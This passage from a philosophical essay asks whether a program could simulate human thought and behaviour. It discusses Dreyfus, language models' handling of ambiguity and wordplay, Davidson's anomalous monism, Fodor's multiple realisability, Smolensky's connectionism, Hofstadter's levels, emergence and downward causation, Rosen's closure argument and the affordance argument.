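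IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined searching with a method that Dreyfus hadn't considered. It looked for the current position among 700,000 stored grandmaster games and favoured moves that strong players had often chosen and won with. Every step followed an explicit rule, but the program drew on the judgement of players who had never put that judgement into rules. Martin and Williams see the same approach in today's language models and think that Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique.

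A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Many of these programs take account of context through an operation called attention. For each token, the program calculates scores for how relevant the tokens around it are. It turns the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … into weights, where the weight of token *j* is

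e<sup>*s*ⱼ</sup> / (e<sup>*s*₁</sup> + e<sup>*s*₂</sup> + …)

The weights add up to 1, and the program uses them to average information from the tokens.

In their history of computer translation in *Machine Translation*, Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024) use the example "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program that relies on hand-written rules and looks at one sentence at a time might translate "duck" as the bird. A language model can take into account the word "football" in the next sentence. Suppose the only relevant words are "saw", "afraid" and "football", with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their weights are then about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so "football" has the most influence on the translation of "duck".

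The scores depend on numbers that the program adjusted during training, as it learned to predict text. No programmer wrote a rule that people duck to avoid footballs. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the performance of language models in translation casts doubt on Dreyfus's criticisms, at least if we judge by behaviour alone.

### How well language models handle odd usage

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five language models with people on remarks that imply more than they state. GPT-4o, now an old model, came close to the human interpretations for all three types of remark tested. Smaller models did less well, which fits earlier evidence that they tend to take indirect remarks literally.

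Language models had more trouble with wordplay and metaphor. *Pun Unintended* (2025) altered puns so that the joke no longer worked, in one case by replacing "attention", which had a double meaning, with "ukulele". Such changes often misled the models, most of which had difficulty telling real puns from sentences with a similar structure. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another when a metaphor was involved. Their performance varied a great deal with superficial features, such as sentence length and how many words the sentences shared.

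A harder test, *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026), put 236 questions by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars to 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some questions contain deliberate typos or confusing wording. In one, a speaker promises "a ton of backstory" and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend may be asking to hear the story or asking the speaker to leave it out, and a model must explain both readings to get full marks.

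The models did best on logical relations between statements and on some questions about conversation. Even the strongest had trouble with ambiguity, literary style, what words refer to, and questions that contain a false assumption. One such question was how a speech of Othello's shows his jealous suspicions, although he makes the speech before he has any. Foster and colleagues conclude that training adds linguistic skills piecemeal and doesn't produce a general linguistic intelligence.

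These results are a weaker objection to language models than they may seem. Foster and colleagues compared the models with experts' ideal answers, and many ordinary speakers might also miss the trick in the question about Othello. The benchmark also requires models to explain the distinctions they rely on. Dreyfus used "the idea is in the pen" to argue that people can understand a sentence without being able to state a rule for its meaning. A model that explains badly may therefore still understand well enough to respond sensibly.

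Language models' errors also differ from the ones Dreyfus predicted. He expected a machine without a rule for an odd usage to guess blindly at its meaning, but GPT-4o's readings of implied meaning were far from blind guesses.

### What Dreyfus's defenders now say

Some philosophers who share Dreyfus's outlook accept this. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that attention can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules about context, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve. Shakeri asks what a machine is doing when it performs a task. A model may give one interpretation a probability of 60% and another 40%, but Shakeri argues that it can't recognise when a situation calls for commitment rather than probabilities, because nothing matters to it. The philosopher Martin Heidegger, on whom both Dreyfus and Shakeri draw, called what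 the machine lacks "care".

Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes co-text, the text that surrounds a word, from context, which also includes the world in which people live and talk. The woman in the restaurant can see the waiter's face and smell the kitchen, whereas a language model has only co-text. Durt thinks models compensate remarkably well for the missing context, because the patterns in their co-text come from people who lived in the world. But Durt doesn't think the models understand what their words mean.

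If Durt and Shakeri are right, a machine could use language well without understanding it or caring about anything. That is relevant to whether a simulated brain would have a mind, but not to whether a program can reproduce behaviour. But Shakeri's claim about commitment is partly about behaviour, so experiments could test it.

Collins and Thorne defend a position closer to Dreyfus's original prediction. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. About a year later, language models could solve it. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had since written about the puzzle, or to corrections made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another version, on which the models' answers differed starkly from people's, and predicted that the models would soon match people's answers in the same way.

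They also describe "overshadowing", in which a standard answer is so common in written texts that models keep giving it even after a small change to the question has made it nonsensical. If they are right, language models lag behind people, as Dreyfus expected of machines that revise their rules only after failing. But models that were getting better at reasoning would also solve last year's puzzles, so the improvement on the Monty Hall problem fits both explanations. A better test would be whether later models do better than earlier ones on new, unpublished versions of the puzzles.

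### Exact rules that nobody can read

Language models show that a digital computer can use words in context even if nobody can state the rules for doing so. But they don't refute Dreyfus's charge of equivocation, and they are a new example of what he had in mind. Every step in a language model is exact arithmetic, but we can know all the arithmetic without knowing any exact rules, stated in terms of meanings, for how the model interprets "the fish is off".

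Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of human-readable rules could capture everything a language model can do. Such rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models.

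The weakness of past expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote down were not enough. Cheng replies that adding more rules wouldn't help, and gives the example of Cook Ding, a master butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force of the last cut, among other things. Cheng thinks separate if-then rules can't capture quantities that continuously affect one another. But a language model running on a digital computer consists of finitely many numbers and exact instructions, so discrete rules completely capture its abilities, although those rules aren't about meanings and there are far too many for anyone to read.

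Exact rules about meanings might exist but be too many for anyone to read. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This rules out a short and perfectly accurate rulebook, but a level can be formalisable even if it takes billions of rules. Our failure to write the rules down therefore doesn't show that they don't exist.

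## Why mental descriptions may not line up with physical ones

There may also be no exact rules about meanings. Four accounts from the 1970s and 1980s treat the brain as wholly physical but give reasons to doubt that the mental level has exact laws. They focus on how descriptions at different levels fit together, whereas Dreyfus argued mainly from how people cope with situations.

### Two ways to predict whether she will keep a promise

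Suppose the woman from the restaurant has promised to pick up a friend at his door at six on Friday evening and drive him to the airport. Will she keep her promise?

A program that simulates her brain, body and surroundings starts from the state of her cells on Friday morning. It computes how ions, muscles and eventually a steering wheel move, using rules that contain no concept of a promise. Because chance plays a part, we run it a thousand times. Let's say that her body is at the friend's door by six in 940 of those runs.

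Her friend predicts in a few seconds that she will come, because she promised, has a good memory and cares about him. He needs no measurements of her brain, and he could reason the same way about anyone he knew well. But his method has exceptions, since she might faint on the stairs or change her mind.

The two predictions are about slightly different things. In one of the 940 runs, she has forgotten the promise and comes only to return a book. In one of the other 60, she hears at five that the flight is cancelled and stays at home, which doesn't break her promise. To use the simulation's output to predict whether she keeps the promise, someone has to decide which physical histories count as keeping it.

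### Davidson: beliefs have to make sense together

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), started from three principles that seem to contradict one another:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or result from them. Her decision to leave, for example, makes her legs move.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law that needs no escape clauses.
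3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The first two principles suggest that a strict law links her decision to the movement of her legs, and the third seems to deny it. Davidson's solution is that laws apply to events only under some descriptions. For example, the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 can also be described as "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii". That description appears in no law of geology, but the eruption still obeyed the laws of geology. In the same way, the event that the friend calls "her decision to leave" may fall under a strict law when a physicist describes it, but not when the friend does.

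If her decision caused her legs to move, a strict law covers both events. Davidson thought that only physics could provide such laws, so the decision must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events are physical events, and anomalous because they follow no strict laws when we describe them in mental terms.

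To support the third principle, Davidson considered how we might define the belief that there is life on Mars in terms of behaviour alone. If a man says "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English and means his "yes" as an answer. Each condition we add brings in another mental term. The friend's prediction has the same problem. She will come if she promised, provided she remembers, still thinks he needs a lift, and doesn't believe something else matters more.

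Some of the missing conditions are physical. A blow to the head or a drop in blood sugar can change what a person remembers or does. Davidson inferred that laws stated only in mental terms could never be complete, because too much from outside the mental level affects it. Strict laws would therefore have to link mental terms to physical ones.

Davidson argued against such mixed laws by comparing beliefs with lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we might doubt our measurements or the rods' rigidity, because we couldn't make sense of length without the rule. Davidson thought rationality plays a similar role for beliefs and desires. We can attribute a belief to someone only as part of a pattern that mostly makes sense, and we have to be ready to revise the whole pattern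 as evidence comes in.

Suppose a certain pattern of neural firing has always accompanied the intention to keep a promise, and scientists find it on Friday in a woman who has promised to drive a friend to the airport that day. But she has sold her car, bought a ticket to Lisbon for that afternoon and told everyone she isn't going to the airport with him. We would conclude that the correlation had failed, not that she intended to drive him. Physicists don't have to make a neuron's behaviour seem reasonable, as we do with a person's, so Davidson concluded that laws connecting neurons with intentions could never be strict.

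Davidson admitted that nothing he could say about this "deserves to be called a proof". Concepts with different standards can sometimes be matched closely. For example, "warmer than" has its own ordering rule, but physicists still explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The argument therefore depends on rationality being a special kind of standard, which is plausible but hard to show.

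A well-known objection to anomalous monism is that it leaves mental properties with no causal role. The philosopher Ted Honderich gave the example of green pears on a scale, which move the pointer because of their weight, while their colour is irrelevant. If someone's decision to keep a promise moves her legs only by falling under a physical law, the fact that it was a decision to keep a promise seems as irrelevant as the colour of the pears.

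According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, the distinction between causation and explanation is crucial to Donald Davidson's view. He held that one event causes another however we describe them, and that the descriptions affect only whether we have explained anything. He also accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical, so if a woman who went out had not decided to go, the physical facts would have been different too, and she might have stayed at home.

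This makes her decision a good guide to what she will do, but critics object that a good guide to an event need not cause it. If all green pears were heavy, their colour would be a good guide to the pointer's movement without causing it. This objection does not weaken the simulation argument, because if mental properties have no effects beyond those of physical ones, a program can ignore them and still get her movements right.

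### Fodor: one kind of event, many kinds of physics

The simplest way to connect two levels is to match their terms one by one. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of the cooks' law that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste indicates hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles is carbon dioxide. The law then follows from chemistry:

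NaHCO<sub>3</sub> + H<sup>+</sup> → Na<sup>+</sup> + H<sub>2</sub>O + CO<sub>2</sub>

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that economics and psychology probably don't reduce to physics in this way. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other.

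Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". To support a law, it would also have to cover every form of money people could ever use. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchanges matched a single physical kind.

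Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that things of one higher-level kind can be physically very different. Fodor thought that psychological kinds were probably like this. The nervous system may achieve the same psychological end by different neural means, in different people or in one person at different times. A suitable machine might do the same without neurons. So although he accepted that each particular mental event is a physical event (token physicalism), he denied that each kind of mental event must match a physical kind (type physicalism).

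On Friday the woman might remember her promise by picturing her friend's face, by hearing "six o'clock" in her head, or by seeing a note on the fridge. Her friend would call all of these remembering, although the events in the woman's brain might have little in common.

Fodor used the same idea to explain why laws about people have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none. Suppose it is a law that people who intend to keep a promise set out in time. The intention can take many physical forms, and nearly all of them lead, by the laws of physics, to some form of setting out, such as starting a car or walking to a bus stop. But if someone has the intention while her blood pressure is dropping sharply, the laws of physics lead to her collapsing instead, which is an exception to the psychological law but not to any physical law.

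We could try to remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of the intention as a separate kind, but we would then lose the general law about intentions that psychologists wanted. Fodor thought it better to keep that law and let physiologists explain the exceptions.

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisability to argue against this view. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. We can't learn about nephrite by testing a thousand pieces of jadeite, so there are no proper laws about jade as such. Kim argued that if intentions are as physically varied as Fodor says, there should be no proper laws about them either. If psychologists do find laws that hold for all human beings, the likely reason is that human brains share some physical structure, and human psychology could then reduce to human neuroscience.

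Money provides a possible reply to Kim. Coins and cheques differ even more than the two minerals called jade, but what we learn about one often applies to the other because people accept both as payment. Intentions might be like money rather than jade, but only research in psychology and neuroscience can determine whether they are. Kim is right, though, that Fodor's view needs to explain why such different physical states follow the same law.

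In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober separates two reductionist claims. The first is that physics can explain each individual occurrence that a higher-level science can explain. The second is that physics can explain every higher-level law. Many philosophers think that multiple realisability refutes both claims, and Sober criticises their argument. The simulation argument requires only something like the first claim, which fits well with Fodor's view, since he expected lower-level sciences to explain even the exceptions to higher-level laws.

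Multiple realisability may even help someone who wants to program a mind. If the same psychology can exist in neurons and in other materials, it might exist in a computer too. Fodor himself suggested that psychologists could classify mental states by the states of an abstract automaton that models the organism.

### Smolensky: rules over concepts are approximations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky discussed networks of simple units in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). These networks were early relatives of the ones in today's language models. Each unit has a numerical activity, which it passes to other units through connections of different strengths.

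Smolensky distinguished following a rule consciously from acting on intuition. A beginner in physics works through Ohm's law step by step, and rules about voltage and current describe her thinking quite precisely. An expert often just sees the answer. Smolensky counted perception, fluent speech and most practised skills as intuition, and hypothesized that intuition has a complete and precise description only at the level of the units.

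An everyday concept such as coffee is a pattern of activity over many of these units, which are not neurons, and the pattern varies with context. Smolensky imagined a network with units for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The last applies to coffee in a cup but not in a can. The patterns for coffee in different contexts are similar but not identical, so a rule that treats coffee as a single fixed symbol is only roughly right.

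One of his examples was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance. Each quantity can go up, go down or stay the same, and 13 of the 27 possible combinations are consistent with the law. If current and resistance both rise, for example, voltage must rise. Some of the network's units represent permitted combinations, and their connections favour answers that fit these combinations.

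While the network works on a question, its units change their values hundreds of times. If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the correct answer, as if it contained Ohm's law as a rule. If the question instead states that current and resistance rose while voltage fell, the network still settles on a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, even if that means violating Ohm's law. Smolensky compared this to the relation between quantum and Newtonian mechanics. The higher-level rules are good approximations under the right conditions, and the exact laws are at the lower level.

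On this account, "if you have promised, go" resembles Ohm's law in the network. The rule describes the woman well on an ordinary Friday. But she might also be exhausted, annoyed with her friend and aware that he could take a train. None of these would keep her at home on its own, but together they might. We would have to compute the activity of the units to find out exactly when they would.

The main objection came from defenders of what they called the classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that the waiter owes the cook money can also think that the cook owes the waiter money. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different order, but Fodor and Pylyshyn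 argued that networks without structured symbols don't explain it. They accepted that a network could describe the machinery on which a classical mind runs, but in that case the mind would still follow exact rules over symbols at a higher level.

Smolensky replied that the argument applies only to networks in which single units stand for whole concepts. In the networks he had in mind, the pattern for a cup of coffee has structure, because parts of it roughly correspond to the cup and to the coffee. But he admitted that representing complex structures this way raised many unsolved problems. Building a network that handles both thoughts about the waiter and the cook would not end the dispute, because the network might implement exact rules over symbols. We would have to examine it to see whether such rules describe it perfectly or only approximately.

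Even if Smolensky is right, a computer can still run the network. He wrote that discrete and continuous machines "can of course simulate each other". He hoped future research on networks might lead to a new theory of analogue computation, which could even challenge the idea that Turing machines can carry out every well-defined computation. But the theorems about noise described earlier make it less likely that brains compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

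### Hofstadter: which levels can be skimmed off

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked whether a programmer could "skim off" the top level of a mind and run it without copying the levels beneath it. This is possible for arithmetic, as in a pocket calculator.

A simple machine shows why this works for some levels and not for others. Suppose a counter displays a two-digit number and doubles it every second, keeping only the last two digits of the result. For example, 12 becomes 24 and 60 becomes 20. The second digit follows an exact rule in which 3 always becomes 6 and 7 always becomes 4. We could program this rule and ignore the first digit.

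The first digit has no such rule. The number 12 becomes 24, but 17 becomes 34, so a first digit of 1 sometimes changes to 2 and sometimes to 3. Probabilities don't solve the problem, because they depend on what the counter did before. If all the numbers from 20 to 29 are equally likely, a first digit of 2 changes to 4 half the time. But suppose the counter has just doubled a number that was equally likely to be anything from 10 to 19. If the first digit is now 2, the number must be 20, 22, 24, 26 or 28, and the first digit changes to 4 three times out of five. Everything the counter does is still easy to compute by doubling the whole number.

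Hofstadter suspected that understanding the real world is more like the first digit. He suggested that in an intelligent program, the number 2 would be a concept with associations such as "couple", "deuce" and the word "too", rather than just a pair of bits. Such a program might not be good at fast addition. The associations that come to mind depend on processes below the level of concepts, so a programmer might have to copy some of those processes too. Hofstadter expected that researchers would have to work at lower and lower levels, closer to the mechanisms of the brain.

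If a woman has agreed to take a friend to the airport, a calendar program can remind her without reproducing the rest of her mind. It only has to store "airport, Friday, six o'clock" and sound an alarm. But if the friend texts "Don't bother, I'll walk", he may have found another way to travel, or he may be offended and hoping that she will come anyway. To respond well, the program would need much of what she knows about him and about people in general.

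Language models are the strongest evidence against part of Hofstadter's view. They often interpret remarks like this sensibly, though their developers neither copied the brain's mechanisms nor wrote rules about concepts. Hofstadter therefore seems to have been right that everyday understanding is hard to program at the level of concepts alone, but probably wrong that the lower levels had to become more and more like a brain's.

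### What the simulation can still do

The four accounts differ on how far the friend's way of predicting could be improved by turning it into a program.

| Account | Where exact laws hold | A program written only in terms of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Physics | Would always need more escape clauses, some of them not about reasons |
| Fodor | Basic physics | Could state real laws, but with lapses that only lower-level sciences explain |
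| Smolensky | The units of a network | Would describe conscious rule-following well and intuition only roughly |
| Hofstadter | The lower levels of the brain | Would work for arithmetic but perhaps not for everyday understanding |

Each account leaves exact laws at some level below reasons, even if some of them give only probabilities. If these lower-level laws are computable, a program can use them to work out how likely the woman is to arrive at her friend's door, just as we can compute the counter without a rule for its first digit. None of the four accounts gives a reason to think these laws are uncomputable.

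The program still wouldn't specify which of its runs count as keeping the promise. Davidson held that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict a single mental event described in mental terms. But we interpret one another every day without strict laws, and we could interpret the simulation's output the same way. If it isn't clear whether the simulated woman has come to drive her friend or to return a book, the simulated friend can ask her, and the program will compute the sounds of her reply.

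Davidson accepted that for each mental term there might be a physical description that fits exactly the same events, since the number of those events may be finite. Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who, at the end of time, finds a physical description that fits every monetary exchange that ever took place. A program could contain such a description as a list of cases, just as it could contain a finite table of everything a person does in her life. But the list would not be a law, because it would not apply to any case that wasn't already on it.

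The four accounts do cast doubt on a theory or program that contains only beliefs, wants and reasons, with exact rules leading from one set of them to the next. They are still compatible with a program that predicts from a person's reasons as well as a good friend does, which is usually accurate enough to tell whether someone will keep a promise.

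## Whether emergence defeats the simulation argument

On all four accounts, exact laws hold somewhere below the level of reasons, so a program could start from those laws. But perhaps a whole brain can do things that the laws of its parts don't account for. People who hold this view often call the mind emergent. "Emergent" has two meanings, and only one is a problem for the simulation argument.

### Weak and strong emergence

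In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives an exact definition of the milder kind. It applies to a system made of small parts that change according to a rule and are affected by outside conditions. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the conditions but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rule one step at a time. The outside conditions include the starting state, anything that enters later and the result of every chance event, so the definition also covers a person who eats, breathes and talks to other people.

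The voltage of a single leaky neuron under a steady current is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it directly for any later time. The activity of billions of connected neurons is probably weakly emergent, as are many patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow one simple rule. Bedau requires that no shortcut exists, so even a being who could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps. It is hard to be certain that a particular case qualifies, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none.

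Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. C. D. Broad had defended a similar idea in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other combinations. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule, but not what ammonia would smell like to us. Broad thought that connecting the molecule with the smell would require an additional basic law, which he called a trans-ordinal law.

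Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. A colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about brains and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers accepts that a physical duplicate of a person would have the same experiences, but attributes this to extra laws of nature that link brain states to experiences.

### Three possibilities for the simulation

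If the mind is weakly emergent, a program that simulates the parts also produces the behaviour of the whole. The program still needs computable laws for the parts, as premise 2 of the simulation argument requires, but it works even if nobody expected the result or can describe it in mental terms. Weak emergence explains why we might have to run the simulation to find out what a person will do, but it gives no reason to think the simulation would be wrong.

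The mind might instead be strongly emergent but have no effect on the brain's particles. A simulation would then get all of the woman's words and movements right. Whether it had experiences would depend on whether the extra laws apply to computers as well as to brains.

The simulation argument is threatened only if the mind is strongly emergent and also acts on the brain's parts, an influence philosophers call downward causation. In that case, as Chalmers points out, the laws of the parts do not fully account for even the parts' own behavior. A simulation based only on those laws would get the brain's behavior wrong, and known physics would be incomplete.

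A ring of five lamps illustrates this. Every second, each lamp copies the state of its left-hand neighbour, except that when all five are on, the top lamp goes off. Someone who had studied the lamps only in other combinations would conclude that each lamp always copies its neighbour, and wrongly predict that five lit lamps stay lit. The extra rule is a configurational law, one that applies only when the whole is in a certain arrangement.

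Once we know this rule for the lamps, we can easily write it into a program, and we might be able to do the same with a configurational law of the brain. Behaviour could then be computable even if premise 1 of the simulation argument were false, as it could be with a non-physical mind that follows computable rules. Strong emergence makes behaviour uncomputable only if the additional laws are uncomputable, and neither Broad's nor Chalmers's definition implies that they are.

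### What downward causation would do to a neuron

Suppose a woman's neuron fires at −50 millivolts (mV), but its inputs bring it only to −50.5 mV. She then decides to raise her hand, and the decision itself makes the neuron fire. One ion changes the voltage by about a millionth of a millivolt, so about 500,000 extra positive ions have to enter the cell to raise it by the remaining half a millivolt. The local voltages, the chemical concentrations and the state of the cell's ion channels can't account for these extra ions.

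The effect might also be subtler. Perhaps an ion channel that would otherwise open 50% of the time opens 51% of the time when she is making a decision. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of observations to distinguish this from chance.

The ideal experiment would compare the same neuron while the woman decides and in a dish, with everything that reaches it locally kept the same, including its inputs, temperature, chemistry and surrounding electric fields. Downward causation predicts that the neuron would still behave differently. Nobody can match the conditions this closely, and researchers who found a difference would first suspect a hormone or an electric field they had failed to measure.

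A whole can also influence its parts in an ordinary way, as when a traffic jam stops a car through the car in front. Bedau accepts this kind of downward causation, which a simulation of the individual cars would reproduce. To defeat a simulation, the whole would have to act on its parts directly. Bedau finds that kind of causation "uncomfortably like magic", because it can't result from adding up what the parts do.

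Bedau also complains that scientists have had no use for strong emergence. Philosophers who defended it kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, which were about 25 years old by 1997. Chalmers finds downward causation coherent but knew of no compelling evidence for it. In 2002 he thought it was most likely to be found in quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a quantum system changes in a special way when someone measures it, and what counts as a measurement may depend on a large-scale arrangement. But physicists can calculate the probabilities of the results, so even this example would not make behaviour uncomputable.

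### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that emergent mental properties have no effects. Suppose the woman's decision makes her hand rise, and that the decision depends on a brain state that is enough to ensure she makes it. Suppose also that physics is causally closed, meaning that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Then some physical state, presumably the same brain state, is enough to make her hand rise. The decision could be a second, independent cause, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at once, but it is hard to believe that this happens every time anyone acts. So either the decision is identical to the brain state, or it has no effect on her hand.

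Emergentists can't say that the decision is the brain state, since they think the decision is something new. They have to either accept that the decision has no effects or deny that physics is closed. Kim thought this put them in an impossible position, because the point of calling the mind emergent was to give it powers of its own.

Critics reply that the same argument seems to show that hearts don't pump blood, because the molecules in a heart already do everything. Kim could answer that a heart's pumping is nothing over and above what its molecules do, but emergentists can't say this about the mind.

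Kim's exclusion argument is of limited use to defenders of the simulation argument, because he assumes that physics is closed, which believers in downward causation deny. The case against downward causation therefore has to come from evidence about how matter behaves.

### Why British emergentism lost its support

The best evidence comes from the history of chemistry. When Broad wrote in 1925, nobody could explain from the behaviour of electrons why atoms form the compounds they do, so it was reasonable to think that chemistry, biology and psychology each had basic laws of their own.

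Quantum mechanics arrived within about a year. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. Biologists later explained heredity and much else in living cells in terms of molecules. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that these discoveries, rather than any philosophical objection, ended the British emergentist tradition. On this account, Broad's view was coherent and might have been true, but the evidence went against it.

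Broad's strongest examples were chemical, and they turned out to follow from the laws of the parts. This doesn't prove that brains contain no configurational laws, since no one has checked every ion in a thinking brain, but someone who now claims that brains are an exception needs evidence from brains. The history of chemistry has less bearing on consciousness, because an explanation of how molecules move may still leave out what ammonia smells like.

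### Rosen: parts that make one another

Some biologists think that the difficulty starts with life, before brains. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued from the 1950s onwards that organisms are not machines. Unlike a car, whose parts are made in a factory, a living cell makes its own parts. Its enzymes build its molecules, and other processes in the same cell build and replace the enzymes. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation", after Aristotle's "efficient cause", which is whatever brings about a change, such as the sculptor who carves a statue.

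*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives Rosen's scheme as three equations:

*B* = *f*(*A*), *f* = Φ(*B*), Φ = β(*f*)

Metabolism, *f*, turns raw materials *A* into products *B*. A repair process, Φ, uses these products to rebuild *f*, and a further process, β, uses *f* to rebuild Φ. But β would then need another process to rebuild it, and so on forever. Rosen stopped the regress by letting the products *B* play the role of β, so that everything that makes something in the system is also a product of the system. He concluded that any computer model of an organism must be incomplete.

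But circular equations can have computable solutions. The equation *x* = cos *x* defines *x* in terms of itself, yet starting from 1 and repeatedly taking the cosine, in radians, gives values that converge on the solution, about 0.739. Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that Rosen's equations have a solution in the lambda calculus, the system Alonzo Church used to define the computable functions.

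Other critics have questioned the proof itself. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues, contrary to Rosen, that β's existence doesn't follow from the rest of the scheme, and proposes treating closure as a postulate about living things. *Integral Biomathics*, a survey of mathematical approaches to life, describes a published critique that concludes Rosen's central proof is wrong.

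In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) defend Rosen's incompleteness claim but accept that a program can simulate the scheme. They reply that symbols referring to one another are different from parts physically building one another. None of a cell's processes can begin unless the others are already running, which the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls the starting problem.

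This is a problem for anyone who wants to assemble a cell from scratch. But the simulation argument starts with the state of a living woman at noon, when all her enzymes are present and working. The problem doesn't arise for living cells either, since each one comes from an earlier cell.

*Closing the Loop* (2024) links Rosen's claim to the different idea that a system can produce uncomputable outputs if it receives uncomputable inputs. That is true, but it doesn't defeat the simulation argument. If the woman read out an endless uncomputable list of digits, her speech would be uncomputable too, even though reading digits aloud is simple. Her mind is computable if a program that received the same digits would produce the same speech.

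### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give another argument, based on affordances. An affordance is something that the surroundings allow an organism to do, as a step allows climbing. People use screwdrivers to turn screws, but also to open paint tins and wedge doors. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block in advance, and we can't deduce one use from another. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

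1. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that organisms will find for an object.
2. A program can work only with the objects, properties and operations it starts with, and with whatever follows from them.
3. Organisms find uses that don't follow from any such starting stock.
4. So "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable".

The second claim is plausible for a planning program of the kind Roli and colleagues describe. Such a program could find that an engine block opens coconuts, but only if its programmer had supplied the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.

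A program that simulates the molecules of a woman, an engine block, a coconut and the room around them contains only the positions and properties of particles and the laws that govern them. It has no entry for "paperweight" or "coconut opener". The hardness of the block's corner follows from how its atoms fit together, so a simulated coconut cracks when it hits the corner. Simulated light travels from the block to the simulated woman's eyes, and her brain responds as a real one would. If the real woman would probably have noticed the corner and picked up the coconut, so would the simulated one.

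This program works only with what follows from its starting stock, but that includes uses nobody listed. The third claim therefore needs much more support than the first provides. Roli and colleagues would have to show that organisms find uses that don't follow even from the physics of the organism and its surroundings, and our inability to list the uses is no evidence of that.

The meaning of "list" also matters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>716</sup> possible texts of 500 characters. Given enough time, a simple program could print them all, including every description of a use for an engine block that fits in that length. The difficulty is picking out the texts that describe real uses, and there may be no general method for that. The woman doesn't need one, because she has to come up with only one use. The question is whether a program can compute how she does it.

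In *The world is not a theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue that set theory can't be applied to affordances. Even if they are right, a physical simulation needs a mathematical description of particles, not of affordances.

### Replies about learning, robots and recipes

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that learning programs discover patterns that nobody programmed into them. They answer that the training data and the programmer's choice of goal still implicitly define the program's possibilities. But if possibilities can be implicit, a person's discoveries may be implicit in the physics of her brain and surroundings, so this answer makes it harder to show that organisms differ from programs.

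Roli and colleagues also point to artificial life, the attempt to evolve digital organisms. In one such system, Avida, organisms evolve new ways of feeding and can become parasites. They argue that these organisms exploit only what Avida's designers implicitly made available, which may explain why such simulations stop producing new kinds of complexity. However, Avida has a small artificial world with its own rules, so its limits are weak evidence about a simulation that includes real chemistry.

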